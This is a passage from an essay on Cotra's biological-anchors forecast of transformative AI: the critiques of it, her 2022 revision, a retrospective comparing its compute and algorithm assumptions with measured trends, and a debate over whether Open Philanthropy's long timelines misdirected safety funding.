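The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained that the report's elaborate biology added little to its assumption that Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, someone will eventually be able to afford almost any computational requirement, even that of rerunning evolution. Alexander replied in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that this is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor will hit the Earth, and that the model is still useful for estimating when the requirement will be met.

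The simplified calculation supports nostalgebraist more than that reply suggests. If the price of computation stopped falling in 2025 and everything else in the calculation stayed the same, the largest affordable run in 2100 would be about 9 × 10^29 FLOP. That is enough to reach the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, but not those of the other four. Unlike a meteor strike, a serious slowdown in chip progress within 75 years is plausible, and Cotra herself distrusted her price forecast after 2040. Leaving out algorithmic progress instead weakens the forecast less. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022) did this, projecting only the size of training runs, and found that they would pass the lowest anchor's median around August 2030 and three of the six medians by 2050.

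Nostalgebraist briefly noted that the algorithmic forecast came from one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra admitted she had done little research on it. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) makes a similar but, in hindsight, more important objection to all three affordability forecasts, because Cotra had spent most of her time on the 2020 requirement.

Marius Hobbhahn wrote in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed rates for prices and algorithms instead of distributions that change over time. Differences in these rates compound. If the requirement halves every two years, it falls about 180-fold in 15 years, but if it halves every 16 months, as in the paper Cotra started from, it falls about 2,400-fold. A model that allowed for both rates would have given more probability to early dates. Hobbhahn changed the code to reflect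 his own views, and in an update to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* he put his median for human-level AI at 2030 or earlier.

### The 2022 revision

In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to about 35%. One reason was that she had originally pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because that would speed up AI progress and lead to the rest of the automation. She had also become less sure that meta-learning was necessary, which made training on short examples more plausible. Deep learning had also kept improving for two more years without running into anything it clearly couldn't do.

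Cotra mostly revised the requirement and what counts as meeting it, rather than her forecast of slow algorithmic progress, which had caused the most error.

### The forecast against what happened

In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Davidson had added the help that AI systems give to AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans for the following years. Alexander applies the results to Cotra in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation, which is impressive because their forecasts implied the enormous data centres of the past few years. They didn't account for training runs getting longer. They were also badly wrong about algorithms, expecting the computation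 needed for a given result to fall 1.3-fold a year when it was falling about threefold.

Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. By Epoch AI's numbers, it grew about 10.7-fold a year, with computation growing 3.6-fold and algorithms improving threefold. Alexander says the forecasters had expected 3.6-fold in total, but this may be a mistake, since he gives the same figure for the actual growth in computation. The rates Cotra set for the years after 2025 combine to give only 2.3- to 2.6-fold growth a year.

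The difference is large over the roughly twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP and the middle of Cotra's distribution. Growth of 10.7-fold a year covers that distance in 12 years, 3.6-fold in 22, and 2.5-fold in 30. That arithmetic ignores the limits in Cotra's model, which matter more than the retrospectives suggest. In the simplified calculation, the budget reaches the medium-horizon anchor's final median of 3 × 10^31 in about 2044. Algorithms have already reached their limit of a thousandfold improvement by 2040, so making them improve faster doesn't bring the date forward. Cotra thought that improvement might last until 2100, but at threefold a year it runs out in a little over six years. If the requirement falls threefold a year with no limit, the date becomes about 2032. Alexander writes that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast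 very close to current expectations, but that also requires removing the limit.

Alexander explains that the rate was so far off because measured progress differs by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and hard ones. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019. Cotra had guessed the opposite, that a narrow benchmark would exaggerate progress.

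The rate is still uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly ten or more, but this figure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to trace the gains to particular inventions and finds many of them small. Splitting a network into specialised parts, of which only a few run at a time, cut the computation needed by a factor of two or three, and five other well-known changes together cut it by a factor of less than 1.5. If much of the gain comes from data chosen to teach particular skills, it may not carry over fully to a model that has to learn unfamiliar jobs, which was Cotra's original concern.

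Total computing capacity has continued to grow, by a factor of 2.6 a year according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, updated in November 2026. The computation used in training runs has grown faster, by a factor of 3.6 a year. The largest runs can keep outgrowing the stock of chips only while companies give them a larger share of it or run them for longer.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 as the date for human-level AI. Cotra's original forecast had given less than a 10% chance of a date that early. Her forecast hasn't strictly failed, because it concerned a tenfold acceleration of economic growth and 2050 is a long way off. One participant in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* still had a median of about 2045 for that acceleration. But the forecast was meant to work by tracking effective compute, which has grown much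 faster than she assumed.

### Did the long timelines misdirect money?

Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion when Alexander published *Biological Anchors*, his essay on the report, in 2022. He thought this was probably most of the money in the field, so a forecast that was wrong by twenty years could have been an expensive mistake. In late 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had attacked the biological method in 2021, charged in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it had held bad beliefs about both timelines and the risk of catastrophe, and that those beliefs had controlled funding and crowded out saner ones. He recalled staff telling him that Cotra's report was representative of the views that would decide whether his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got money. He asked for evidence,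 beyond tolerance of internal dissent, that anyone with shorter timelines had had real power over grants before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Shah, whose research centre Open Philanthropy had funded, agreed that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the organisation in 2020, a median of 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin would be about right. He said this made little difference to grants for technical research, because people usually prefer to work on scenarios where AI comes soon, which are easier to influence, whatever the median. He also remembered a staff member refusing to tell him their view for fear that grantees would adopt it. He thought the forecast date was too late mainly because the forecast left out AI's own contribution to AI research. Davidson's model added that contribution, and one of its engineers confirmed that the basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021,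 well before ChatGPT.

Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, answered Yudkowsky's question more directly. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had funded work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. He cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that AI risk would not have been such a high priority without at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

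Karnofsky said much the same about his own decisions. Between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. In 2021 he published an estimate of at least a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. He now thinks it more likely than not by about 2031, so he accepted that his timelines may count as bad. But he thought doing what people with shorter timelines wanted would often have been worse, since many of them favoured more money for alignment research and less effort on policy.

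This did little to change Yudkowsky's mind. He compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of serious flooding within the week while someone else is trying to get passengers into the lifeboats. In his view, funders who think disaster is distant and unlikely end up paying for papers that do more harm than good. Another participant pointed to a grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy had considered amounts from $500,000 to $1.5 million and, according to this participant, chose the lowest because of the signal it would send.

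Karnofsky's 2016 post, which Shlegeris cited, is the best evidence in the exchange because it was written before anyone had a reputation to defend on this point. It shows that early dates influenced how much priority AI got. It doesn't show whether a median of 2035 would have led to larger grants or different recipients. The evidence on that question in the thread is mostly the recollections of people who gave the money, received it or wanted more of it. Open Philanthropy was not slow compared with other forecasters of the time. In 2022, the XPT superforecasters predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, while Cotra had already forecast $1 billion for 2025.
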